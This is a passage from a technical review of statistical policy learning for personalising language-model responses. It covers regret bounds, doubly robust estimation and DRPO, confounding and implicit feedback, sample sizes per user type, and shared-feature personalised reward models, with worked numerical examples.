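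The √(K/n) scaling is more reliable than the absolute numbers. For equally common types, Manski's upper bound is about 0.61 · √(K/n), some 20 times the lower bound. The required sample size grows with the square of that factor, so the two bounds leave it uncertain by a factor of about 400. Tetenov acknowledges that neither general bound is sharp.

A developer can also add types as data accumulate, but the regret bound then shrinks more slowly. If the number of types grows with the square root of the number of users, halving the bound takes 16 times as many users instead of four.

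### When few users are close to indifferent

The worst case needs many people whose effects are small enough to mistake but large enough to matter. If such people are rare, regret falls faster. Kitagawa and Tetenov express this with a margin condition:

P(|τ(X)| ≤ t) ≤ (t/η)^α for all t up to η

The larger α is, the fewer people have effects near zero. If the class also contains the best unrestricted policy, the bound shrinks like (v/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

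| Users with effects near zero | Exponent | Extra data that cut the bound to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on their number (α near 0) | 1/2 | 100 times |
| Their share falls in proportion to t (α = 1) | 2/3 | 32 times |
| None within some distance of zero (α very large) | close to 1 | 10 times |

The two-style example belongs in the last row, because no one's effect is smaller than 0.10. With 1,000 verdicts per style and type, the general bound is 0.014, while Hoeffding's inequality with the true effects bounds expected regret at less than 0.00001.

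Luedtke and Chambaz (2017), in *Faster Rates for Policy Learning*, show that regret eventually falls faster than 1/√n even without a margin condition. It also falls faster than the standard error of the best policy's estimated value, so a developer may have a nearly optimal policy well before knowing precisely how good it is. But *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) points out that this result holds for one fixed population at a time, with constants that depend on that unknown population. A developer therefore can't use it to work out in advance how many users will be enough. The margin condition can be used for this only if outside knowledge supports it. Tetenov's example is a planner who already knows that the effect rises or falls steadily with some characteristic.

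### Best in the class, on average

Since regret counts only from the best policy in the class, which may itself be poor, the full shortfall has two parts:

(best possible value − best value in the class) + (best value in the class − value of the learned policy)

A regret bound covers only the gap between the learned policy and the best policy in the class the learner can choose from. It doesn't cover approximation error, the gap between that best-in-class policy and the best possible policy, which more data can't reduce while the class stays the same. Suppose the right response depends on a user's expertise, but the policy can use only the age of the account. With enough data, the learner will find the best cutoff on account age, but experts with new accounts will still get answers meant for novices. A richer class usually reduces approximation error but raises the regret bound.

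The bound also applies to regret averaged over all the samples the developer might have drawn. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) observes that policymakers have only one sample and care more about the regret they actually incur. A low average still limits the chance of large regret from a single sample, because regret within the class cannot be negative. If expected regret is 0.01, the chance that actual regret exceeds 0.10 is at most one in ten.

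The more serious problem for personalisation is that regret is an average over people. If a group makes up a share p of the population, average regret is r, and no other group has negative regret, the group's own regret can be as high as r/p. In the two-style example, giving everyone style A has an average regret of 0.03, which means a regret of 0.03/0.2 = 0.15 for each member of the minority. With 200 equally common types, an average regret of 0.01 allows a regret of 2 for any one type. This is twice the whole outcome scale, so the average alone guarantees nothing to any single type.

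Manski's group-by-group rule avoids this if the experiment recruits enough people of every type, because the regret bound of 0.43/√n then holds within each type. A restricted policy class doesn't give this protection, because the best policy in the class may itself serve one group poorly for the sake of the others.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2025), in *Leave No One Undermined*, describe a German mentoring programme for disadvantaged adolescents. Mentoring improved the labour market prospects of those from the poorest backgrounds and worsened the prospects of those from somewhat better-off homes. If the planner may not use family background to decide whom to mentor, maximising the average outcome means mentoring everyone. Average regret is then 0.12 on the study's index, but it is zero for the poorest group and 0.22 for the better-off group, which makes up slightly more than half of the adolescents.

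Kitagawa and colleagues propose minimising the average of squared regret instead, which penalises large losses more heavily. The planner would then mentor a randomly chosen 88% of adolescents. Regret falls from 0.22 to 0.19 in the better-off group but rises from 0 to 0.08 in the poorest one. The result is slightly more equal but much worse for the adolescents whom the programme was helping, which suggests that changing the objective is a weak substitute for being able to tell the groups apart. Objectives that directly protect the worst-off group raise a similar difficulty.

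Finally, the bounds assume that future users resemble past ones. If the mix of users changes but nothing else does, a policy that gives every type its best style is still the best, but a pooled policy may no longer be, as when the minority in the two-style example grows past 40% of users. Kitagawa and Tetenov show how to reweight old data to match a new mix, as long as each style's effects on each type of user have stayed the same. Reweighting won't help if users' tastes have changed, or if a new version of the model writes its step-by-step answers differently.

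### Who bears the cost of learning

So far, regret has measured only how well a policy learned from existing data would serve later users. A system that learns while it operates also makes mistakes along the way. Cumulative regret adds up the losses of everyone it serves, including the early users it experiments on.

Suppose the system in the two-style example assigns styles by coin toss to its first 1,000 users and makes no mistakes afterwards. Half of the 800 majority users get B and lose 0.10 each, a total of 40. Half of the 200 minority users get A and lose 0.15 each, a total of 15. Cumulative regret is 55, equivalent to losing 55 satisfied users. Giving everyone A would have produced a regret of 30 over the same period, 25 less than the experiment. After the experiment, the system's regret is 0.03 per user lower than if everyone got A, so it makes up the difference after another 833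 users. The extra regret falls on the majority, though, and only the minority gains from what the system learns.

Online methods, which statisticians call bandit algorithms, give fewer users the worse option by shifting them towards the better one as evidence comes in. According to *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information*, they can avoid such mistakes only if users are diverse enough that following the best policy shows how each option works. Otherwise, any method must give people the worse option many times. This happens in the two-style example if the types have nothing in common, because the best policy never gives the majority style B and so produces no evidence about how they would like it.

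Athey and Wager note that learning online has the advantage of known propensities, because the experimenter controls who gets which treatment. Adusumilli, Geiecke and Schilter (2020), in *Dynamically Optimal Treatment Allocation Using Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using existing data where possible, because it avoids some of the expense and ethical problems of new experiments, and because online methods are slow when outcomes take a long time to appear. In their job training application, the wait was three years. A tutoring system that aims to improve exam results instead of satisfaction would face a similar delay.

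Learning from existing data also relies on exploration, but the burden fell on earlier users. The κ in Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound depends on how much exploration took place. If a company's past system always gave each kind of user the style it predicted would be best, κ is zero and the bound is infinite, however many conversations the company has stored.

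## How does doubly robust policy learning work, and does it carry over to language models?

Doubly robust policy learning is a method for choosing a policy from data in which some people were more likely than others to receive a given option. Stored conversations are often like this because they rarely come from a controlled experiment. For example, a past system may have given step-by-step answers to novices more often than to experts, without recording the probabilities. The analyst estimates both how people respond to each option and how likely each person was to receive it. If one of these estimates is accurate, errors in the other do little harm.

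### From data to a policy

In the version that Athey and Wager analyse, the analyst first fits two models. The outcome model, m̂(x, w), predicts the outcome for a person with characteristics x under option w, where w is 1 for the treatment and 0 for the alternative. The propensity model, ê(x), predicts the probability that this person received the treatment. The analyst splits the data into parts called folds, often five or ten, and makes the predictions for each fold with models fitted to the other folds. This procedure, called cross-fitting, prevents each person's own outcome from influencing the predictions about them.

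The next step is to calculate a doubly robust score for each person from the predictions, the option received (W) and the actual outcome (Y):

Γ = m̂(X, 1) − m̂(X, 0) + [(W − ê(X)) / (ê(X) · (1 − ê(X)))] · (Y − m̂(X, W))

The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect for people like this one. The rest of the formula corrects this estimate using the gap between the person's actual outcome and the prediction for the option they received. The gap gets more weight if they were unlikely to receive that option.

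Suppose the outcome model predicts satisfaction of 0.6 with the treatment and 0.5 without it, and the propensity is 0.2. Someone who received the treatment and was satisfied (Y = 1) has a score of

Γ = 0.6 − 0.5 + [0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8)] × (1 − 0.6) = 0.1 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.1

No treatment can raise satisfaction by 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this is not a sensible estimate for one person. Scores become meaningful when the analyst averages them. If both models are right, people with these characteristics have the following scores:

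| Option received | Satisfied | Share of people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Yes | 12% | 2.1 |
| Treatment | No | 8% | −2.9 |
| Alternative | Yes | 40% | −0.525 |
| Alternative | No | 40% | 0.725 |

The average is 0.1, which is the true effect.

Finally, the analyst searches the policy class for the rule with the highest total score among the people it would treat. This is equivalent to a weighted classification problem in which each person is labelled "treat" if their score is positive and "don't treat" if it is negative, and is weighted by the size of the score. The satisfied person who received the treatment therefore counts four times as much as the satisfied person who didn't. Exact solutions can be slow to compute. Zhao, Laber and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient augmentation and relaxation learning for individualized treatment rules using observational data*, replace the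 count of misclassified people with a smoother penalty that is easier to minimise, and prove that the resulting rule is still doubly robust.

### Why the errors multiply

Now suppose both models are wrong. True satisfaction with the treatment is 0.7 instead of the predicted 0.6, so the true effect is 0.2. The propensity model gives 0.25, but the true propensity is 0.2.

| Method | Estimated effect |
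|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 0.10 |
| Propensity weighting alone | 0.03 |
| Doubly robust score | 0.18 |
| Truth | 0.20 |

Write m₁ and m₀ for the true average outcomes with and without the treatment, and e for the true propensity. The bias of the average score is then

(m̂₁ − m₁) · (1 − e/ê) − (m̂₀ − m₀) · (1 − (1 − e)/(1 − ê))

Each part is an error in the outcome model multiplied by a relative error in the propensity. Here the bias is −0.1 × 0.2 = −0.02. If either model is exactly right, the bias is zero.

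The product of two errors can also be large, so two poor models can do more harm together than one of them would alone. If the propensity model had given 0.05 instead of 0.25, the bias would be +0.3, three times the error from using the outcome model alone.

With more data, the product of the two errors shrinks faster than either error. Flexible machine learning models often learn slowly, and may need 16 times as much data to halve their error. But if both errors halve, their product falls to a quarter, and so does the ordinary sampling error with 16 times the data. The analyst can therefore use slow-learning methods for both models without reducing how quickly the policy improves with more data.

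Cross-fitting matters because flexible models can memorise their training data. In the extreme case, an outcome model reproduces every training outcome, so Y − m̂(X, W) is zero for everyone and the correction disappears. The score is then just the model's prediction, including any noise it has absorbed. Cross-fitting predicts each person's outcome with a model trained on other people, which leaves real prediction errors to correct. However, the policy search can still overfit subgroups, because it uses everyone's scores.

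### The cost of rarely tried options

Low propensities make the scores noisy. If both models are right, the variance of the scores among people with the same characteristics is σ₁²/e + σ₀²/(1 − e), where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the outcome under each option. With satisfaction rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this gives:

| Propensity of the treatment | Variance of the score | People needed for equal precision |
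|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 1,000 |
| 0.20 | 1.51 | 1,540 |
| 0.05 | 5.06 | 5,170 |
| 0.01 | 24.25 | 24,750 |

An outcome model reduces this problem but cannot remove it. At a propensity of 0.2, propensity weighting alone would have a variance of 3.62, more than twice that of the doubly robust score. Zhao and colleagues explain that weighting alone evaluates a rule using only people who received what the rule recommends, while the outcome model uses data from everyone.

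### What Athey and Wager proved

Athey and Wager show that observational data can give the same square-root regret bound as an experiment with known propensities. In large samples, expected regret is at most about

60 · √(v · S / n)

where v is the VC dimension of the policy class, n is the number of people and S is a measure of how noisy the scores are. In the setting closest to the examples here, the result requires that:

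- the data include every characteristic that affects both which option people received and how they fared
- overlap holds
- the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than 1/√n
- the policy class is not too complex for the amount of data.

They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on 0.33 · √(v · S / n) when the effects are about as small as the sampling error. But the upper bound holds only in the limit of large samples, so developers can't use it to work out what to expect from a given number of users, as they can with Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound.

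However, Athey and Wager's bound is much less sensitive than Kitagawa and Tetenov's to a few people with very low propensities. Suppose 1% of users had a 1% chance of receiving the treatment and everyone else had a 50% chance. Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound depends on the lowest propensity, so these few users make it 50 times as large. Athey and Wager's bound depends on S, which is an average over all users, so it grows by only about 11%.

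The doubly robust form matters because the search requires small errors for every policy in the class at once. Athey and Wager show that the bias from the two models stays small for all of these policies. They note that it is far from obvious whether other methods achieve this, even those that are just as precise for a single policy.

Athey and Wager tested the method on GAIN, a welfare-to-work programme in California. Four counties ran their own randomised trials, with 19,170 people in total, and offered the programme to between 50% and 86% of participants, depending on the county. Athey and Wager pooled the data and left county out of the models, which created the kind of confounding found in observational data. A simple comparison of averages gave an estimated earnings gain of $208 a quarter. The doubly robust estimate was $141, close to the $146 they obtained using each county's true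 propensities.

They then set the programme's cost at $140 a quarter, so that offering it to everyone would gain almost nothing, and looked for a policy. On their measure of improvement over random assignment, a two-level decision tree based on doubly robust scores reached 0.080, compared with 0.029 for a similar tree based on propensity weighting and 0.063 for a rule that followed a flexible model's effect estimates. Each figure has a standard error of 0.028, so the ranking is only suggestive.

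GAIN also shows that the models can use information that the policy does not. White participants were more likely to be offered the programme and earned more without it, so leaving race out of the models would have caused bias. Athey and Wager included race in the models but not in the decision tree that served as the policy. A developer could likewise adjust for users' age in the models without letting the policy use age to choose responses.

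### Applying the method to pairs of responses

Language models usually learn from comparisons, which have no separate outcome for each response. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) adapt the score to comparisons in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. They assume that a reference policy, π_ref, generated both responses to each prompt and that a person then chose between them. They want to estimate how often people would prefer a new policy's responses to π_ref's.

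Their preference model, ĝ(x, y, y′), predicts the probability that a person prefers y to y′, and so takes the place of the outcome model. The reference policy takes the place of the propensity. Let Z be 1 if the person chose y₁ and 0 if they chose y₂, and let w₁ and w₂ be the new policy's probability of writing each response divided by the reference policy's. The score for one comparison is

ψ = ½ · E[ĝ(x, y, y₁) + ĝ(x, y, y₂)] + ½ · (w₁ − w₂) · (Z − ĝ(x, y₁, y₂))

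where the average E is over responses y from the new policy. Suppose the preference model predicts that the new policy would win 55% of the time on this prompt. The new policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write y₁ and half as likely to write y₂. If the preference model gave y₁ a 60% chance and the person did choose it, the score is 0.55 + ½ × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.85. When w₁ and w₂ are equal, the correction is zero, because the choice between y₁ and y₂ then says nothing about which policy is better.

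The average score converges to the true preference if either the preference model or the reference policy is right. Xu and colleagues' training method, DRPO, maximises this score minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Its regret bound contains the product of the errors in the preference model and the reference policy. DPO's bound contains the full error in the reference policy, while the bound for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains against a separate reward model, contains the full error in that reward model.

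They checked the estimator on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences so that they knew the true value, 0.681. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference policy wrong by using the model from before fine-tuning. When both were wrong, the estimates hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons. When either was right, the error fell substantially, and when both were right, it was close to zero by 1,500 comparisons.

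The training results are more mixed. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the reference policy was somewhat wrong, DRPO beat seven variants of DPO with win rates between 57.5% and 98.5%. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and did about as well as DPO. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so they do not show how much people would notice the difference, or whether any particular group would.

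The score also uses no information about the person who made the choice, so DRPO, like ordinary preference training, trains a single policy for everyone that favours the majority.

Double robustness is still valuable when users differ, because differences between users make the usual preference model wrong. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half of users value response a 4 points above b, and b and c equally, while the other half value a and b equally, and b 4 points above c. Across all users, a beats b 74% of the time, and b beats c equally often. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these figures predicts that a beats c 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%. With a known reference policy, DRPO's correction can recover the true average preference.

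Tailoring to user types would require a separate estimate for each type u. The preference model would become ĝ(x, u, y, y′) and the new policy would become π(y | x, u). If the earlier system already tailored its responses, the reference policy would also depend on u. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the causal assumptions must then hold within each group of users. The developer would therefore have to record each user's type, and users of every type would have to compare a wide enough range of responses. Accuracy on the majority's preferences would not reduce the bias for a minority whose preferences the model predicts badly.

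### When the mix of users changes

A policy may also serve a different population from the one that supplied the data. In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Mandal (2026) uses doubly robust scores to find the policy that does best under the least favourable mix of people within a chosen distance of the mix in the data. The policy's regret under that least favourable mix still shrinks at the square-root rate if the product of the two models' errors shrinks at least that fast.

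Mandal measures a policy by its advantage, its value minus the value of doing the opposite for everyone. In the two-style example, giving everyone style A has an advantage of 0.05 when the minority makes up 20% of users, but −0.05 if the minority grows to 60%. Giving everyone style B reverses the signs. If the developer cannot tell the types apart and either mix is possible, the robust choice is to toss a coin for each user, because its advantage is zero whatever the mix. Distributional robustness is mainly useful in such cases, since a policy that gives each type its best style remains the best under any mix.

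In a version for known groups, most of the bias comes from the smallest groups, because their outcome and propensity models are the least accurate. Mandal recommends collecting more data from these groups or, if that is impossible, improving their models.

To test the method, Mandal simulated data based on GAIN, with 400 people in each of three training counties and 1,500 in each of three test counties. One version of the method focuses on the 30% of people for whom a policy does worst. It beat ordinary policy learning in test counties such as Alameda and Butte. But Mandal also reversed the effect of education in the simulation, so that the programme helped better-educated people in the training counties and harmed them in the test counties. The theory covers changes in who the people are, not changes in how a given person responds, so it does not explain this success or give a reason to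 expect it elsewhere. The developer must also decide how large a change to guard against, and Mandal offers no way to choose this from the data.

### Overlap when the action is a text

In medicine, researchers must estimate the probability that a doctor prescribes a drug. Language models have a clear advantage here, because a developer who sampled a response can calculate its exact probability from the model, the full input and the sampling settings, which makes the propensity part of the doubly robust score correct. Without those records, the developer must estimate the reference policy, which is especially difficult if the responses came from several models.

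Overlap can still fail when the propensities are known. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, or pieces of words. If a new policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely than the old policy did, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely, and its comparison gets an enormous weight in the average. The new policy may also produce responses that the old one would practically never have produced, and for those the estimate depends entirely on the preference model.

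Xu and colleagues assume these ratios have an upper limit, and in practice they clip the largest ones. Clipping reduces noise but removes part of the correction for errors in the preference model. The penalty for drifting helps keep the ratios small, though it also limits how much the responses to two user types can differ.

Treating the response's style as the action is safer. The system could choose at random between an instruction to answer directly and one to answer step by step, and record the probability. If each instruction has probability one half, the propensity is one half however long the response is. Random instructions also fill gaps in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a lack of informal answers to questions about work.

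With this simplification, the experiment still can't separate the effect of directness from that of brevity, and a policy that chooses between two styles will miss any improvement that needs a third. These limits are reasonable for a developer with limited data, because the alternative is to estimate the effects of texts that almost nobody has seen.

### What double robustness cannot repair

Both models can be wrong in the same way if the data omit a confounder, something that affects both the option people receive and how they fare. Kallus and Zhou (2018) give the example of hormone replacement therapy in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*. An observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but in the parallel randomised trial, the rate of heart disease rose so much that the researchers stopped the treatment early. Kallus and Zhou warn that when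 confounders are unobserved, any standard method, including doubly robust ones, may learn policies that do more harm than good.

A developer who samples the responses can avoid much of the confounding, because everything that influenced the choice of response, apart from chance, was in the model's input. Confounding returns if the analyst no longer has the whole input, for instance because a user has deleted the memories that shaped the answer. It also returns when users choose the type of response themselves. Students who turn on a study mode may be more motivated than those who don't, and might have learned more in either mode. Even when the system chooses responses at random, the results for a prompt apply only to the kind of people who write it.

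Kallus and Zhou address this by assuming a limit on how far hidden factors could have shifted the propensities and choosing the policy with the best worst-case improvement over current practice. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* combines this idea with doubly robust estimation. Both approaches make a policy more cautious, but the analyst has to choose the limit and cannot tell from the data whether it is large enough.

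Self-selected feedback causes a different error, because users decide whether to respond. Suppose the minority in the two-style example likes 50% of direct answers and 65% of step-by-step ones. They copy half of the direct answers they like but only a fifth of the step-by-step answers they like, because those are longer and less convenient to paste. They therefore copy 25% of direct answers and 13% of step-by-step ones. A developer who counts copying as satisfaction will wrongly conclude that the minority prefers direct answers, even if the styles were randomised and the propensities are known.

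In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem using three datasets with known ratings. They hid the ratings and recorded a user as copying a response only when the user both liked it and was inclined to act. They measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
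|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied response as disliked | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Standard doubly robust method | 10% | 23% | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 31% | 52% | 79% |

The doubly robust method did worse than the naive one on two of the three datasets. It adjusts for how likely users are to give feedback, but it still counts uncopied responses as disliked, so it estimates the wrong outcome. Wang and colleagues instead estimate separately how likely a user is to like a response and how likely they are to act on it. Their guarantee applies only if these estimates are right, and copying data alone show only the product of the two probabilities. A developer could address this by asking a random sample of users for ratings, although people's ratings may be a poor measure of what helps them.

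## How much data does each user type need, and how far can users share it?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the minority in the two-style example really prefers step-by-step answers. Each user rates one answer, in a style that the system picks by coin toss. With the error rates that trial planners usually accept, 5% for false alarms and 20% for missed differences (known as 80% power), the number of people required for each style is

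n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the satisfaction rates with the two styles, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates. For the minority's 0.50 and 0.65, n is 167, so the developer needs 334 minority users. That means about 1,670 random users if the minority makes up 20% of them, and about 16,700 if it makes up 2%. In the second case, 98% of the ratings come from people outside the group.

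A developer who only wants to pick the better style, and judges the policy by its regret, needs less data. With 58 minority users per style, the minority's better style comes out ahead about 95% of the time. Getting that many requires 580 random users for a 20% minority and 5,800 for a 2% one. The required number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so if the minority preferred step-by-step answers by 0.075 instead of 0.15, every sample size here would be about four times as large.

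### Differences between groups

Detecting that two groups respond differently usually takes more data than detecting an overall effect. An overall estimate uses everyone's ratings, while a comparison between groups subtracts one noisy estimate from another, each based on only part of the data. If a group makes up a share p of users and all ratings are equally noisy, detecting a difference between groups takes 1/(p(1 − p)) times as many users as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

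| Share of users in the smaller group | Users needed, relative to an overall effect of the same size |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times |
| 20% | 6 times |
| 2% | 51 times |

With two equal groups, detecting a difference between them that is as large as the overall effect takes 4 times as much data as detecting the overall effect with the same power. Differences between groups are often smaller than the overall effect, and detecting one half its size takes 16 times as much data.

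Crossing effects are an exception because they partly cancel in the overall average. In the two-style example, the groups' effects differ by 0.25, while the overall effect is only 0.05. Detecting the difference takes about 740 users, compared with about 2,900 for the overall effect. However, a difference between the groups' effects doesn't prove that the groups prefer different styles. To show that, the developer has to know which style each group prefers, and the minority's 334 ratings are still the limiting factor.

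### Partial pooling

A developer with too few ratings from a group can use everyone else's ratings to improve the estimate. Partial pooling does this with a weighted average:

estimate = w · (the group's own average) + (1 − w) · (everyone's average)

w = b² / (b² + s²/n)

Here n is the number of ratings from the group, s is the standard deviation of single ratings and b is the standard deviation of the true averages across groups. The weight on the group's own data rises with the number of ratings, and it rises faster when groups differ more. With b = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the formula becomes w = n/(n + 100), so a group's own data get half the weight at 100 ratings.

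Partial pooling largely prevents subgroup overfitting when the groups are alike. In the earlier weekday example, the wrong style came out ahead in nearly one group in five. With 25 verdicts per style, partial pooling gives a group's own ratings a weight of only 0.2, and the wrong style comes out ahead in about one group in 10,000.

The same formula can hurt a group that really is different. If the minority's ratings match its true preferences, its estimates are:

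| Minority ratings per style | Weight on its own ratings | Estimated effect of B over A (true effect +0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | −0.01 |
| 100 | 50% | +0.05 |
| 900 | 90% | +0.13 |

With fewer than 34 ratings per style, the developer would typically give the minority the majority's style. This error disappears as data accumulate, but a small group may take a long time to provide enough ratings. The result also depends on b, which developers usually estimate from how much group averages vary beyond what chance would produce. If most groups are alike, the estimate of b is small, and the estimates for the few unusual groups are pulled most towards the average.

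### Shared features

Personalised reward models, unlike partial pooling, make use of how people differ. They assume that tastes vary along a few common dimensions, such as length, formality or technical depth. The developer can learn these dimensions from everyone's comparisons and then needs only enough data from each user to place that person on them.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse how much data this takes. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy on people's judgements.) They write the reward of user i as

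rᵢ(x, y) = θᵢ · ψ(x, y)

where ψ converts a prompt and response into k features that are the same for everyone, and θᵢ contains the k weights that user i gives them. Suppose N users each supply m comparisons. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the value of a user's learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

√( k · C / (N · m) + k / m )

where C measures the complexity of the reward models. The first term covers the features, and all users share this cost. The second covers the user's own weights, and only that user's comparisons can reduce it. With linear features, C itself grows with the number of users, so the bound levels off at about k/√m however many people join.

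Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than the order of √(k/m). A user with 40 comparisons would therefore need 160 to halve this limit, however many other people have contributed. Sharing helps by making k small. A language model's feature vectors contain thousands of numbers, and fitting a separate weight to each of, say, 4,000 would take about 400 times as much data per user as fitting ten.

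The upper bound requires that every user's true reward be a combination of the shared features and that users' weights vary about equally in all k directions. The second condition is harder to meet when only 2% of users have a particular taste, because the pooled data contain little evidence about that taste.

If there is too little data to fit even k weights per user, the developer can learn one reward model per cluster of similar users. Park and colleagues prove a bound for this approach that has two terms. The first grows with the number of clusters, because each adds a model to fit, and the second reflects disagreement within clusters, which more clusters can reduce.

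### What later methods share

In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement that all users' rewards fit one set of features. They start from a common reward model and adjust its parameters for each user by adding the product of two thin matrices, B · Wᵢ. B is the same for everyone and sets the directions in which the parameters can change, while Wᵢ sets how far they move for user i. On the Reddit TL;DR summary dataset, the method predicted 74.65% of choices correctly, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. The looser assumption introduces an error that depends on how diverse users are.

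In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe each user as a mixture of K prototypes with weights that add up to one. They prove that with enough users, the number of comparisons each person must supply grows with K instead of with the size of the feature vector. A new user only has to supply enough data to set their weights.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses just two shared reward functions and concentrates on finding good starting weights for them. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, simulates the arrival of new users during training. It adjusts one user's weights by a single step on a tenth of that user's training data and measures the error on the rest. It then changes the shared starting weights and the reward functions so that the same step would leave less error. Without this simulation, average accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.8% to 63.1%.

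*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a system that starts with no data. Simulated students arrive one after another, and each asks 24 questions. For every question, the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles, and the student picks one. The system learns from completed sessions which combinations of tastes are common, and uses this as its initial guess about the next student. It sometimes shows a less promising pair if the student's choice should help it do better later in the session.

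| Study | Users | Feedback per user | Result with sharing | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | New TL;DR users, with choices set by a rule | 10 comparisons | 91.6% of choices predicted | 55.4% for a pooled model |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,287 PRISM participants | About 3 conversations | 65.3% of choices predicted | 64.4% for a pooled model |
| Cai and colleagues | 40 TL;DR annotators | 50 or 100 comparisons | 69.6% of choices predicted | 67.8% for a pooled model |
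| Puech and colleagues | 350 simulated students | 24 choices | 44–48% of excess regret removed | 27–30% when learning each student alone |

The system must always show a second answer besides the best one, so some regret remains even with perfect knowledge. Excess regret in the last row is the regret above that amount. The percentages are relative to showing random pairs. Showing everyone the best fixed pair of styles removed only 5–22%.

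The most impressive result, from Chen and colleagues, comes from the easiest test, a version of TL;DR in which the majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority always prefers the shorter one. One comparison is enough in principle to tell which group a user belongs to, so ten is plenty. When Cai and colleagues ran the same method on PRISM, where people chose according to their own tastes, it scored 61.5%, below the pooled model's 64.4%.

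Their own method leads by only 0.9 points on PRISM, and part of that lead comes from a newer base model. With the older model that most of the comparison methods use, it scored 64.9%. Most of the other personalised methods did no better than the pooled model on PRISM. Three conversations may be too few to learn someone's tastes, but the small gap between personalised and pooled training in PRISM-X suggests that there may also be little to gain from personalising on these data. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

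Clustering has done well where feedback is scarce. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated walking robots with 30 scripted users, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 short movements as good or bad. The method assigns each user to the cluster whose reward model best explains that user's labels, refits the models and repeats. Each model also gives a small weight to users outside its cluster, so that a model for only two or three users doesn't overfit their mistakes.

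Average satisfaction was higher with three or five clusters than with either one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. This largely held after the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. A few policies are also easier to test for safety than 30, which matters for devices such as powered exoskeletons. But every scripted user judged movements by a weighted mix of the same three features, so the population had the kind of common structure that makes sharing work.

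### The limits of anonymous comparisons

All of these methods need to know which choices came from the same person. Many preference datasets don't record this, or contain only one or two choices from each person, and adding more anonymous data can't solve either problem.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how little a win rate determines. Suppose two responses each win half of their comparisons. At least three situations could produce this result:

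| What lies behind the 50–50 split | How often two people disagree | How often one person gives different answers when asked twice | Share who would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Only the second situation is a reason to tailor responses. Anonymous choices look identical in all three, so no statistical method can tell the situations apart from those choices. For a small subset of the data, developers could ask the same people the same question again to identify lasting disagreement, and let people decline to choose to identify hidden ties. However, people may repeat an answer because they remember it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

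Comparing more responses can also help. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) considers two hidden user types that each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. With n responses, there are 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 relative scores for each type and the share of users who belong to the first type. Two responses give one win rate for three unknowns, while five give ten win rates for nine unknowns. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that with five or more responses and data on every pair, the win rates determine a two-type mixture, apart from rare special cases.

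That result has limited use for chat, where people seldom compare the same five responses to the same prompt. It also assumes unlimited data and exact Bradley–Terry choices within each type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues recommend richer feedback for this reason, such as choices among three responses instead of two. Even when the data determine what the types prefer, the system still needs information about each new user to identify their type.

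Anonymous comparisons can also mislead a developer who wants only one policy for everyone. Suppose 60% of users prefer A by 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale and 40% prefer B by 4 points. B has the higher average score, but A wins 54% of comparisons. Users with a 2-point preference choose their favourite 88% of the time, and users with a 4-point preference do so 98% of the time, so the comparisons barely reflect how much stronger the second group's preference is.

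Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many repeat answers solve this problem. One of their methods asks each person to compare the same pair d times. If A wins W of these comparisons, the person's estimated preference for A is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))

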